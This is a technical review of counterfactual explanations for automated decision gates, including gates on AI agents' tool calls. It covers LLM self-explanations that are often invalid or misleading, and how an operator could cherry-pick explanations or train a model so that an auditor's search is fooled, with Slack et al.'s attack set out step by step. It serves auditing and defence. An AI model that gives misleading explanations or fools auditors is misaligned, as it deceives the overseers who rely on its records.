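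Unstable predictions do not explain the models' failures. Of the invalid counterfactuals that Llama 3.3 70B produced on the income task, 91% remained invalid under all 50 wordings. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues also report that models can calculate the distance measure reliably. The remaining explanation is that the models predict their own behaviour badly. Neither greater general ability nor extra reasoning clearly helped.

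Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that open models of up to 70 billion parameters often gave invalid counterfactuals. They also found that a model's verdict on the changed text depended heavily on whether the original verdict and the request for a counterfactual were still in the conversation. The re-run check should therefore start a new conversation that contains only what the gate would normally see.

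Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models are better at editing a text to reverse their own prediction about it. They tested ten models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each model made a prediction, edited the text as little as possible to reverse it, and then classified the edited text. The share of edits that reversed the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Model size had a correlation of 0.87 with this share, but only 0.32 with how close the edited text was to the original.

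The difference in tasks may explain why Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no such trend. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will usually change how a model classifies a review, whereas reversing an income prediction with the smallest change requires finding a precise threshold. Payment limits and similar rules are more like the income task. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may do better on either task.

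Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits were then smaller and a closer match to the passages that human annotators had marked, but they reversed the prediction less often. An auditor would probably have found these edits more convincing, even though they described the models' behaviour less accurately.

More favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who asked whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict its other decisions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases covering subjects such as health, business and ethics. Another language model saw the decision in one case and predicted the decision in the other, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation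 delivered:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).*

The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would be a gain of 25%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

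However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are consistent if a model can often identify which facts matter to its decisions but not how far they would have to change. Its explanation is then a reasonable source of changes to try, and re-running the gate with those changes shows what belongs in the record. The explanation will miss some changes worth trying. In Tafveez's experiment, the change of presentation that flipped so many decisions appeared in only 20% to 68% of the models' new explanations. Asking a model to imagine the re-run is no substitute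 for doing it. In Xu's tests, safety monitors told to imagine a second run stayed at chance (50.4%), while those given a real one reached 90.0%.

### When a language model explains a rule gate's denial

An organisation can keep written rules for the decision and use a language model only to explain it. The verdict is then exact, but the explanation may still leave out what would reverse the verdict, as in the public housing example. Arunkumar V tested how often this happens.

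Arunkumar V drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with a single reason from each of seven rule systems, for a total of 420. Twenty language models, ranging from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the explanations. The larger models explained only the 210 denials with several reasons. Under the standard prompt, each model received the request, the verdict and the policy, and had to write two to four sentences for the audit log. The study scored 141,750 explanations, including those written under variations of this prompt.

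The score is called recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would get the request allowed while the goal facts stay fixed. It must therefore cite a changeable fact from every reason for the refusal. For the €4,200 payment, "the vendor was unverified" is correct but lacks recourse validity. Adding "and no manager had approved" gives it recourse validity.

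A language model identified which facts each explanation cited. Arunkumar V compared its output with hand labels for 200 explanations, and the two agreed on recourse validity for 95% of them. The table shows the scores for denials with several reasons.

| Models | Range across models | Average with four or more reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 12% |
| 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 89–99% | 76% |
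| 5 frontier models | 92–99% | 84% |

Reasoning made a large difference. With little or no reasoning, the four models in the middle row scored between 40% and 77%. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew, and six of the nine runs in the lower two rows fell below 80% when there were four or more. Three frontier models were also run with more reasoning effort on these harder cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 76% to 78%.

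#### Why checking correctness misses the problem

Most evaluations of explanations check whether the stated reasons are correct. Arunkumar V tested whether this also identifies explanations with recourse validity, meaning that a requester who followed them would be approved. The test used AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen valid explanation above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Checking whether the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for denials with a single reason, among the smaller open models, and 0.49 for denials with several reasons, across all 20 models. Of the 17,859 explanations that completely covered at least one reason, 37% would still have left the requester denied.

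Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty. When Arunkumar V asked three of them whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. They did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, although Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An organisation that can run its own gate can test the change directly, so it does not need a judge for this.

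#### What improves the explanations

Arunkumar V tried the obvious remedy, which was to ask three of the smaller models to say exactly what would need to change, as a counterfactual record does. This had little effect, moving their scores by between −6 and +2 percentage points. Other remedies worked better.

| Remedy | Recourse validity |
|---|---|
| Ask for every rule that causes the denial | Up 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models that began below 90%; up 5 points at most for frontier models |
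| Ask for every rule, with reasoning switched on | 97–98% for the two models tested |
| Supply every reason, computed from the gate | 95% on average for three smaller models |

Asking for every rule makes explanations longer and less precise. The smaller open models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of the eleven, a smaller share of those facts belonged to any reason. The models also need access to the policy. Without it, Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58%.

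Recourse validity is a generous standard because it counts an explanation as successful if any new values for the cited facts would work, even values the explanation never mentions. Arunkumar V therefore also ran the gate on the specific changes that explanations proposed. When three smaller models had to say what should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something specific enough to test. Only 17% to 21% contained advice that got the request allowed.

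The same models did better when the prompt listed a smallest set of facts to change, but their advice still worked only 30% to 69% of the time. The prompt gave the current values of those facts but not the new ones, which the models had to work out, and this may explain some of the failures. Across 13 models writing directly to the requester, the advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases. Only two of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were frontier models, and nobody manually checked the step that extracted the proposed changes. Even so, a record should take both the facts and their new values from the search, and use a language model only to put them into sentences, if at all.

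### Explaining blocked tool calls

Arunkumar V repeated the test on the synthetic gate for agents' tool calls. For 100 calls blocked for several reasons, six of the models gave explanations with recourse validity 49% to 78% of the time. The order of the rules in the prompt affected these results but never a verdict. Reversing the list raised Llama-3.1-8B from 32% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 71% to 87%. When told that the order had no meaning and asked for every rule, all six reached at least 90%. This gate is easier than the benefit rules because its reasons share many facts.

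An earlier benchmark by Arunkumar V scored explanations against the same gate's exact reasons and gave a full score to any explanation that covered one reason completely. In the later study, that measure was no better than chance (AUROC 0.48) at identifying recourse when a denial had several reasons.

A language model might do better if it could experiment on the gate. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) gave models a request and its verdict but not the policy. A model had up to 30 turns to find a reason for the verdict. It could submit altered requests and ask whether a given set of facts was enough to force the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 58% of 120 cases, and in 75% when the prompt told it to remove any fact that the verdict did not need. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, mainly because it often answered in the wrong format. Of its usable answers,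 92% were right.

A simple program found a reason every time with the same tools. It starts with all ten facts, leaves out one at a time, and restores a fact only if the verdict could change without it, which takes ten questions. On a subset of 64 cases, Haiku used about 17 questions and was right 81% of the time. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate the program. It reached 92% on the gate it was trained on but only 48% on three other policies. A gate that can answer these questions can run the program itself, then use the reasons to compute the changes that would reverse the verdict.

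An explanation in words can still help the agent. The LEANGUARD gate returns its failed rules with unverified hints. Sankar and colleagues found that agents later corrected 48 blocked actions with this feedback, compared with 34 after a bare denial. Task success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points for four of the five models tested, but fell by 5 points for the largest model.

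## Which change should be recorded when several would do?

For most decisions, more than one change would have reversed the outcome, so an organisation that keeps counterfactual records has to choose which one to record. Even an organisation with no wish to mislead can't simply record the smallest change, because which change is smallest depends on how the organisation measures size.

### How the unit decides the answer

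Suppose a gate gives each payment a risk score and denies any payment that scores at least 0.5:

*score = 0.4 × amount / €10,000 + 0.3 if the vendor is new.*

An agent asks to pay €6,000 to a new vendor. The amount adds 0.24 to the score and the new vendor adds 0.30, for a total of 0.54, so the gate denies the payment. It would have permitted any amount below €5,000 to the same vendor, or the full €6,000 to an established one. Each change alters one fact, so both are minimal, and the number of facts altered can't determine which change to record.

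Choosing which one to record requires a rule for comparing a change in euros with a change in vendor status. If a change in vendor status counts as one unit, the choice depends on how many euros count as one unit.

| Euros in one unit | Size of the amount change | Size of the vendor change | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | just over 2 | 1 | Vendor |
| €5,000 | just over 0.2 | 1 | Amount |

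Researchers usually take the unit from past data. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) follows Wachter and colleagues in dividing each numerical difference by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of past values from their median. If a company's past payments were €1,000, €1,500, €2,000, €2,500 and €3,000, the median is €2,000 and the deviation is €500. For a company that paid €1,000, €5,000, €10,000, €15,000 and €20,000, the deviation is €5,000. If both companies ran the same gate on the same €6,000 request, the one with smaller payments would record the vendor change and the other would record the amount change.

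*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several other distance measures and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. One of them, Gower distance, divides each numerical difference by the full range of the data. If the data included a single past payment of €500,000, the €1,000 reduction would count as only about 0.002 units, and changing the amount would almost always be the smallest change.

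There is no neutral method that avoids this choice. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider methods that always return at least one change, give only new values, and always reverse the decision. They prove that every such method is equivalent to ranking all possible changes and returning whatever ranks highest. The ranking can differ from one request to the next, so the theorem does not guarantee that a method treats similar requests alike. An organisation that wants consistent records has to choose a ranking and keep to it.

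### Hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that counterfactuals help people only under conditions that their advocates rarely state. Changing a fact must correspond to something a person can do, different facts must be comparable on one scale, each fact must be able to change without affecting the others, and the model must stay the same. The paper is mainly about loan applicants. Most of these assumptions are even less likely to hold for agents' actions, although an auditor depends on some of them less than an applicant does.

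A lender's advice to increase income is vague, because an applicant could do so by changing jobs, getting a raise or working longer hours. "Vendor established" is just as vague. It might mean that procurement had completed its checks, that the company had paid the vendor several small invoices, or that someone had edited a field in a database. An auditor needs to know which of these the gate would have accepted, so the record should state where each fact comes from.

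The problem of scale is worse for agents than for lenders. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equates $5,000 of annual income with a year of employment, and a competitor whose data equates $10,000 with a year. Income and employment at least have units, but commands don't. The command `rm -r build/*` deletes the contents of the folder `build`. With one extra space it becomes `rm -r build /*`, which deletes that folder and then tries to delete everything else on the machine. The command `find build -mindepth 1 -delete` looks very different from the first command but does almost the same thing.

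Mothilal and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure distance between categories such as occupations, so they count any change of category as one and no change as zero. Applied to emails, this rule counts replacing an outside recipient with a colleague the same as replacing them with a competitor.

Barocas and colleagues suggest that the most sensible common scale is how much money, time or effort a change really takes, though this varies from person to person. For agents, this scale would skew the records. An agent can lower an amount in a fraction of a second, whereas procurement might need a week to approve a vendor, so the record would nearly always name the amount. In the €6,000 case, that would leave out the vendor's status, which added more to the score. Barocas and colleagues have a similar worry that in credit decisions, naming the easiest change can hide that the decision depended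 largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

Facts also tend to change together. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, and may be refused again. The steps in an agent's history are more strongly linked, because earlier steps affect later ones. Suppose a gate blocks an email because the agent opened a confidential file three steps earlier. Deleting that step from the stored history reverses the verdict, but an agent that had never opened the file would probably have written a different email, or none. Re-running the gate confirms how it responds to the edited history, but can't show that this history could have happened.

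Other facts are linked by definition. A different email address usually means a different employer, country and clearance, so a search that changes only the address describes a recipient who does not exist. A search can follow these links if someone writes them down as rules. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses rules that forbid impossible combinations of values, which leaves fewer changes to choose from. On census data, its proposed changes were 16.1 units apart on average, compared with 21.7 for DiCE, the tool from Mothilal and colleagues.

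Lenders retrain their models, so their advice may be outdated before an applicant can follow it. This matters less to an auditor, because a record that names the policy version remains true of that version. But the measure of distance can change even when the gate does not. If the unit of distance is calculated from past payments, every new payment can change it, so two identical denials a month apart may have different "smallest" changes. The record therefore has to identify the distance rule and its units as well as the policy version.

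Barocas and colleagues add that a model's output may not move steadily in one direction as an input changes. Suppose the gate also refused payments between €4,900 and €5,000 because they look like attempts to stay under a limit. "Any amount below €5,000" would then be false, and the record would have to give the range of amounts that pass.

### How much methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much the choice of explanation method matters. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets, then explained 200 decisions by each model with 12 methods, ten of which produce counterfactuals, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

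In one case, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow working in local government earned less than $50,000 a year. To reverse the prediction, two of the methods changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. Another changed her race, marital status, age and native country, which made her a married 17-year-old from Hong Kong. One method found no change that would do this. Together, the methods changed 13 of the 14 facts about her.

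Across all the datasets, at least one of the ten methods changed a given fact about 62% of the time for random forests and 63% for neural networks. At least one method left a given fact unchanged 99.6% of the time, which Brughmans and colleagues present as a sign of how easily someone could keep a fact out of an explanation. The 99.6% is less striking because some methods change few facts to begin with. The method that changed the fewest changed about 15% of them on average, so it alone would leave a given fact unchanged about 85% of the time.

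The overlap between pairs of methods is better evidence. DiCE and another method, SEDC, are both designed to make small changes, yet on average SEDC left alone 71% of the facts that DiCE changed in random-forest decisions. Two versions of a method called NICE, which have nearly the same goal, differed by only 8% to 17%. The amount of disagreement depended on the dataset and the methods, but hardly at all on the type of model that made the decision.

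According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), this "disagreement problem" arises because methods define a minimal change differently. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from changes that were larger than necessary. One method altered 74% of the facts on average, and many of its answers would have been shorter without the parts that made no difference. A gate with written rules avoids this source of disagreement when an exact search can list every minimal change, leaving only the choice among them.

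Readers' preferences don't identify one best measure either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including the number of facts changed and the distance from the original. Overall, six of the seven had almost no correlation with the ratings.

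Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity, and found no clear pattern for heart disease. Their questionnaire used 1 as the best rating, and they don't mention reversing the scale, so the two preferences may be the other way round, though they would still conflict. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

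### What to write down

An organisation can record every minimal change, a varied selection of them, the one that comes first in a fixed order, or only how close the decision was and which facts decided it. For the €6,000 payment, the entries might read as follows.

| Approach | Entry |
|---|---|
| Every minimal change | Amount below €5,000, or vendor established |
| Diverse set of two | Amount below €5,000, or vendor established |
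| Fixed ordering, with vendor status first | Vendor established |
| Margin and decisive facts | Amount too high by €1,000; decisive fact: new vendor |

#### Every minimal change

Recording every minimal change requires no distance rule and leaves the organisation no choice about which to record, but the list can be very long. For example, ten independent reasons of two facts each produce 1,024 minimal changes. The record can instead store the ten reasons, which contain only twenty facts. Each minimal hitting set of those reasons is the set of facts that one of the changes must alter. For other policies, the list of reasons is longer than the list of changes.

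Storing extra changes costs little, but reading them takes time. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment in which Narayanan and colleagues gave 600 people explanations made of rules. Extra rules and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did. A list that recombines a few facts should therefore be easier to read than an equally long list that keeps introducing new ones. Experts may want more than the minimum. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes.

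Showing outsiders the whole list of counterfactuals can reveal the model if the list is long enough. This isn't a risk with an internal auditor who can already read the policy.

#### A diverse set

When the full list is too long, or the gate is a learned model and no full list is available, the record can hold a few changes that differ from one another. Mothilal and colleagues search for a set that minimises

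*average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the request − λ₂ × diversity.*

The average miss penalizes changes that fail to reverse the verdict, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other two terms. The program calculates diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities, in which two changed requests at distance d have a similarity of 1/(1 + d). For a set of two, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². Two identical changes score 0, two that are one unit apart score 0.75, and two that are three units apart score 0.94.

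They tested this on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, asking for up to ten changes at a time. Nearly all the changes were distinct and reversed the decision. On one loan dataset, the changes were up to eleven times as varied as those from simpler methods, but more varied changes tended to be further from the original case.

Mothilal and colleagues used a very simple model as a stand-in for a reader. They trained it on the original case and its counterfactuals, then had it predict decisions about similar cases. It did about as well as LIME, an established explanation method that used 5,000 samples per case. This suggests that a handful of varied changes can convey a good deal about how a gate treats similar requests, although no people took part in the test.

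The search uses the distance rule both to keep changes close to the request and to make them differ from one another. It also starts from random points, so two runs can return different sets of changes unless the record stores the starting points. Rewarding variety can produce larger changes than necessary, such as an established vendor combined with an amount of €1,000. Before recording each change, a program should undo as much of it as possible without altering the resulting decision.

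*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) proposes pooling the answers of several methods. Pooling gives more candidates but still requires a rule for choosing among them.

#### A fixed ordering

*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) points out that the desired qualities of a counterfactual often have no common scale, and that researchers rarely defend the way they combine them. Some methods rank the qualities by priority instead. A company could prefer the change that alters the fewest facts, then break ties with a published list that ranks vendor status first, then approval, then amount. If changes were still tied, it would choose the one with the smallest change in value. The company would never have to weigh a difference in euros against a change of vendor. Anyone who applies the ordering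 to the same candidates gets the same answer, and the entry takes one line.

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built a more elaborate version for smart homes, where rules control devices such as lamps. Their system generally discards changes the user cannot make, such as different weather, and scores the remaining candidates on the number of changes, their size, their timing and how unusual the circumstances are. A formula called TOPSIS combines the four scores by measuring how close each candidate is to the best values and how far it is from the worst. The best and worst values come from the current list of candidates, so adding a third candidate can reverse the order of the other two, which cannot happen with a plain priority list. Their study of 17 people compared the system's explanations with ordinary causal ones but did not test whether the formula chose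 the best change.

Any fixed ordering leaves the same changes out of the record every time. If vendor status comes first, the record of every denial like the €6,000 one would name the new vendor, and an auditor who counted a year's denials might conclude that the amount never mattered. If each entry also gave the number of other minimal changes, readers would at least know that alternatives exist.

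#### The margin and the decisive facts

A record could name the decisive facts without describing a hypothetical request. Amgoud and Cooper define a necessary reason as a set of facts where changing all of them, to any other values, reverses the decision. In the €6,000 case, the vendor being new is a necessary reason for the denial. The amount is not, because raising it would leave the denial in place. Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better than ordinary counterfactuals because they are short and do not list every possible new value.

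Some decisions provably have no decisive set of facts. If the agent asks to pay €13,000 to an established vendor, the score is 0.52 and the gate denies the payment. Raising the amount or making the vendor new would not change the verdict, but cutting the payment by just over €500 would. The record can capture this by including a margin for the amount, in euros.

Recording a separate margin for each number avoids the need for a common scale, and the entry grows with the number of facts rather than the number of combinations. But this method fails when changing any one fact would not reverse the decision. For the €4,200 payment to an unverified vendor without a manager's approval, every margin would be blank.

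#### Combining them

For a gate with written rules, the log can store the complete list of changes, or the reasons, for software to search. It can then show the reader the first change in a fixed ordering and the number of others. For a learned gate, the best available substitute is probably a few varied changes with the unnecessary parts removed, plus a margin for each important number.

Under either arrangement, the organisation still has discretion over the ordering or the distance rule. Barocas and colleagues say that decision makers should, at the very least, disclose how they generate their explanations. Brughmans and colleagues recommend that they also document why they chose a method and submit their reasons to a third party for review.

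## Can the organisation keeping the record choose a flattering one?

The payment gate permitted the unapproved €3,900 payment to a verified vendor, but would have denied it if the amount had been just over €100 higher or the vendor had been unverified. Recording the amount counterfactual would show an auditor that the payment was a close call, but the company could record only the vendor counterfactual, which makes the payment look routine. Re-running the gate would confirm either one, so that check doesn't stop the company from choosing the more flattering record.

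An organisation needs no technical skill to choose a flattering counterfactual from several true ones. If its gate is a learned model, it can also train that model so that an auditor's own search for counterfactuals gives misleading results.

### What counts as cherry-picking

A company has to record something, and methods chosen in good faith often give different results, so a convenient choice doesn't prove dishonesty. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, therefore defines cherry-picking relative to a procedure, which consists of the models, the search methods and a rule for ranking the results and breaking ties. The models and methods produce a set of candidate explanations for each decision, and a company cherry-picks if it reports one that does not rank first. If a search uses random numbers, each seed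 (the number that starts the random sequence) counts as a separate method, because each may give a different answer.

In their example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman in temporary work who earns €25,000. The model would have approved any of these five changed applications.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Work | Age | Facts changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
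| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender ranks candidates by how few facts they change, e1 comes first and reveals that gender affected the decision. Reporting e2 or e3 instead would be cherry-picking. But the lender can look at the candidates and then announce that it ranks them by Euclidean distance, which puts e3 first and leaves gender unchanged. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, with each fact scaled to run from 0 to 1. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when a provider withholds the rule it really used and discloses another that looks just as reasonable.

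The result is fragile because the lender scales income by its range across the original application and the candidates, and that range depends on which candidates are included. It is currently €10,000. If the search had also found a weak sixth candidate, aged 35 with a permanent job and an income of €45,000, the range would double and e1 would return to first place, with a distance of 1.011 against 1.021 for e3. A lender could therefore change the winner by leaving out a candidate that nobody would have reported anyway.

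Hinns and colleagues' definition has a gap. They judge an explanation by the ranking the provider actually uses, so if a lender's actual rule is to avoid mentioning gender, e3 may well be the best explanation under that rule. The definition works better if it refers to a rule the lender has already committed to.

Besides changing the ranking, a provider can switch between search methods, which Brughmans and colleagues showed can keep almost any fact out of an explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adds that even one method can generate many explanations for the same decision, so a provider can choose among them without switching.

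### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picking with different amounts of access. In their test, a model predicted people's income from census data, and a provider secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status.

#### Full access to the stated procedure

With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the seeds and the ranking rule the provider claims to use. The provider ran one of DiCE's search methods with ten seeds, which gave ten candidates for each decision. When the provider claimed to choose the closest candidate, the auditor could repeat the search and see that some reported explanations were not the closest.

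When the provider claimed to choose the candidate that changed the fewest facts, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first 10 decisions. Of the explanations reported for the first 100 decisions, 8 changed more facts than necessary. Candidates often tie on the number of facts they change, though they rarely tie on distance. For example, if one candidate changes marital status and occupation and another changes occupation and working hours, the provider can report the second and still follow its stated rule.

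The size of the audit therefore matters. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider a provider that falsifies m of its n answers to an auditor who already knows the correct answers to k of them. The chance of catching the provider is

*1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,*

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a check from an ordinary question. If 8% of a company's records contain a detectable switch and the company can't tell which ones the auditor will check, 10 randomly chosen checks have a 57% chance of finding one. Reaching 95% takes 36 checks, or 74 if the company can recognise half of them.

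The auditor in this example compared only the number of facts changed, and so could not detect a switch between tied explanations. A stated tie-break rule would make such a switch easier to detect, because the procedure would then have one correct answer for each decision and the auditor could check whether the company reported it.

#### Partial access

An auditor may have the code but not the random seeds. To test how much the seeds matter, Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each of the 100 versions twice, once with all facts free to change and once with the sensitive ones fixed, and averaged the number of changed facts over 500 decisions. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the average was lower when the sensitive facts were fixed.

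A provider can get shorter explanations by excluding some unhelpful facts from the search, even though the unrestricted search could have found the same explanations. The search replaces one randomly chosen fact with another person's value, then two facts, then three, and stops as soon as the prediction flips. With some unhelpful facts excluded, it can reach that point after replacing fewer facts. An auditor who knows only that the explanations are short can't tell whether the provider restricted the search or had a lucky random seed.

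The provider can also search for a flattering run. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article on how to verify automated decisions, points out that an operator can re-run a random process until it gives the preferred result, and that a computer can make thousands or millions of attempts in minutes. If nine in ten runs mention an awkward fact, an operator who tries 22 seeds has a 90% chance of finding one that omits it. Publishing the seed afterwards lets others reproduce the chosen run but proves nothing about the other runs.

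#### Explanations alone

Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the provider may use any model, search method and ranking. In that case, people who know nothing about the model or the search couldn't detect it even by pooling the explanations they received. Any explanation could have come from some combination of model and method, and some ranking would put it first, so the explanation can't contradict the procedure.

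Even a partial restriction can help. If a lender claims to use a linear model, which adds up weighted facts, a higher income must either help all applicants or hurt them all. A set of explanations in which extra income helps men and hurts women would prove that claim false. An auditor could apply the same test to a payment gate that its operator describes as a simple risk score.

### Models trained to mislead the search

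Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest owner can corrupt the model itself. Their auditor checks whether refusals are harder to reverse for one group than another. The auditor uses a standard search to find a counterfactual for each refused case, then compares the average distance between case and counterfactual in each group.

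The attack exploits the local minima that can trap these searches. The owner trains the model so that a search from any ordinary application gets stuck at an answer that requires large changes from the applicant, and so that the average size of those changes is about the same for both groups. The owner also learns one small adjustment to the data that leads the search to an answer requiring much smaller changes. In one illustration, the adjustment alters a man's age by half a year. The auditor sees equal treatment, while the owner can quietly apply the adjustment to applicants from the favoured group.

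Training has two stages. The first finds a small change that makes the model likely to approve the favoured group's refused applications, while keeping the model accurate. The second holds that change fixed and adjusts the model to equalise the costs that the auditor will see and to reduce the cost once the change is applied. To do this, the owner must know how adjusting the model's weights moves the counterfactual. Slack and colleagues derive a formula for this from the objective that the search minimises, so the owner needs to know that objective but not the details of the auditor's software.

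They tested the attack on data about German credit applications and US communities. In the communities data, the model predicted violent crime, and the protected group was communities with a mostly Black population. The table shows the average costs for the communities data.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group after the small change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
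| Version that favours fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Search guided by typical cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

For three of the four methods, an auditor would have seen almost no difference between the groups. Accuracy was between 77.9% and 81.1%, compared with 81.2% for a normally trained model. The attack was weaker on the credit data, with reported reductions of 1.8 to 2.2 times. Some of those figures don't match the average costs printed beside them, so the results on the communities data are more reliable.

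Slack and colleagues tried several defences against the attack on Wachter and colleagues' method. When the search started from a slightly randomised version of each case, the reduction fell to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Starting from a completely random point was less effective, and the reduction was still 4.3 times. Removing facts from the search also weakened the attack. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters did too, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

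The owner in these experiments knew which search the auditor would use. Slack and colleagues did not test whether the attack would still work against a different search, so an auditor should keep the choice private or use several. They also call for searches that are guaranteed to find the best answer.

### Fixing the rule before the verdict

If a gate has written rules and considers few facts, an auditor can get this guarantee by checking every combination of those facts. The largest of Arunkumar V's rule systems has 5,376 combinations, and evaluating them all at the speed of Chowdary and Sural's access-control system would take less than a fifth of a second. There are too many possible amounts of money to test each one, but the rules divide them into a few ranges, such as up to €4,000 and above €4,000, so the auditor needs to test only one amount from each.

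The auditor can then derive every minimal change for every record and compare the results with the log. This search can't get stuck in a local minimum, and it needs no seed. If the record for the €3,900 payment contains only the vendor's status, the auditor will see that the amount is missing. The auditor will also have every alternative the company tried and discarded, however many there were.

If each record contains only one change, the company should have to choose its selection rule before it sees any verdicts. Suppose 1,000 decisions each have two minimal changes. A company that chooses freely each time can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different logs. If it must follow one priority order for the gate's ten facts, it can produce at most 3,628,800, one for each possible order, and it has to choose the order without knowing which log will result.

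The rule has to cover everything that could affect the answer. Hinns and colleagues recommend disclosing all settings and seeds, and limiting the search by number of steps rather than by time, since a time limit gives different results on different computers. They also suggest requiring either a set of seeds declared in advance or a fixed method of combining the results from several seeds. *Accountable Algorithms* adds that the operator must not be able to control or predict the random choices, and that the first result must be binding.

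The company and the auditor can meet these conditions by choosing the seed together. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system for checking explanations of confidential models. The company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes its model and its secret random number without revealing them. The person requesting the explanation then sends a second random number, and the sum of the two becomes the seed. The company therefore can't choose its number to suit the case, and the person requesting the explanation can't predict the seed.

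*ExpProof* also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that the company carried out the calculation correctly. This prevents the company from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs that use similar tools to show that every decision followed the same policy.

Yadav and colleagues tested their system on LIME, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision, rather than on counterfactuals. But one version starts by looking in a few random directions for the nearest case with the opposite verdict, which is a crude counterfactual search. For a small neural network, each proof took nearly five minutes to produce and 0.3 seconds to check. Proving 1,000 records would take about 81 hours on their server, so a busy gate would probably have to prove only a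 sample. An internal auditor who can see the model doesn't need a proof, because they can re-run the search.

An operator can still choose a flattering rule when the rule must be fixed in advance. It can try every priority order on last year's log and commit to the most flattering one. If this year's requests are similar, the new log will be flattering too. Someone other than the operator should therefore choose the order, or the record should include every minimal change.

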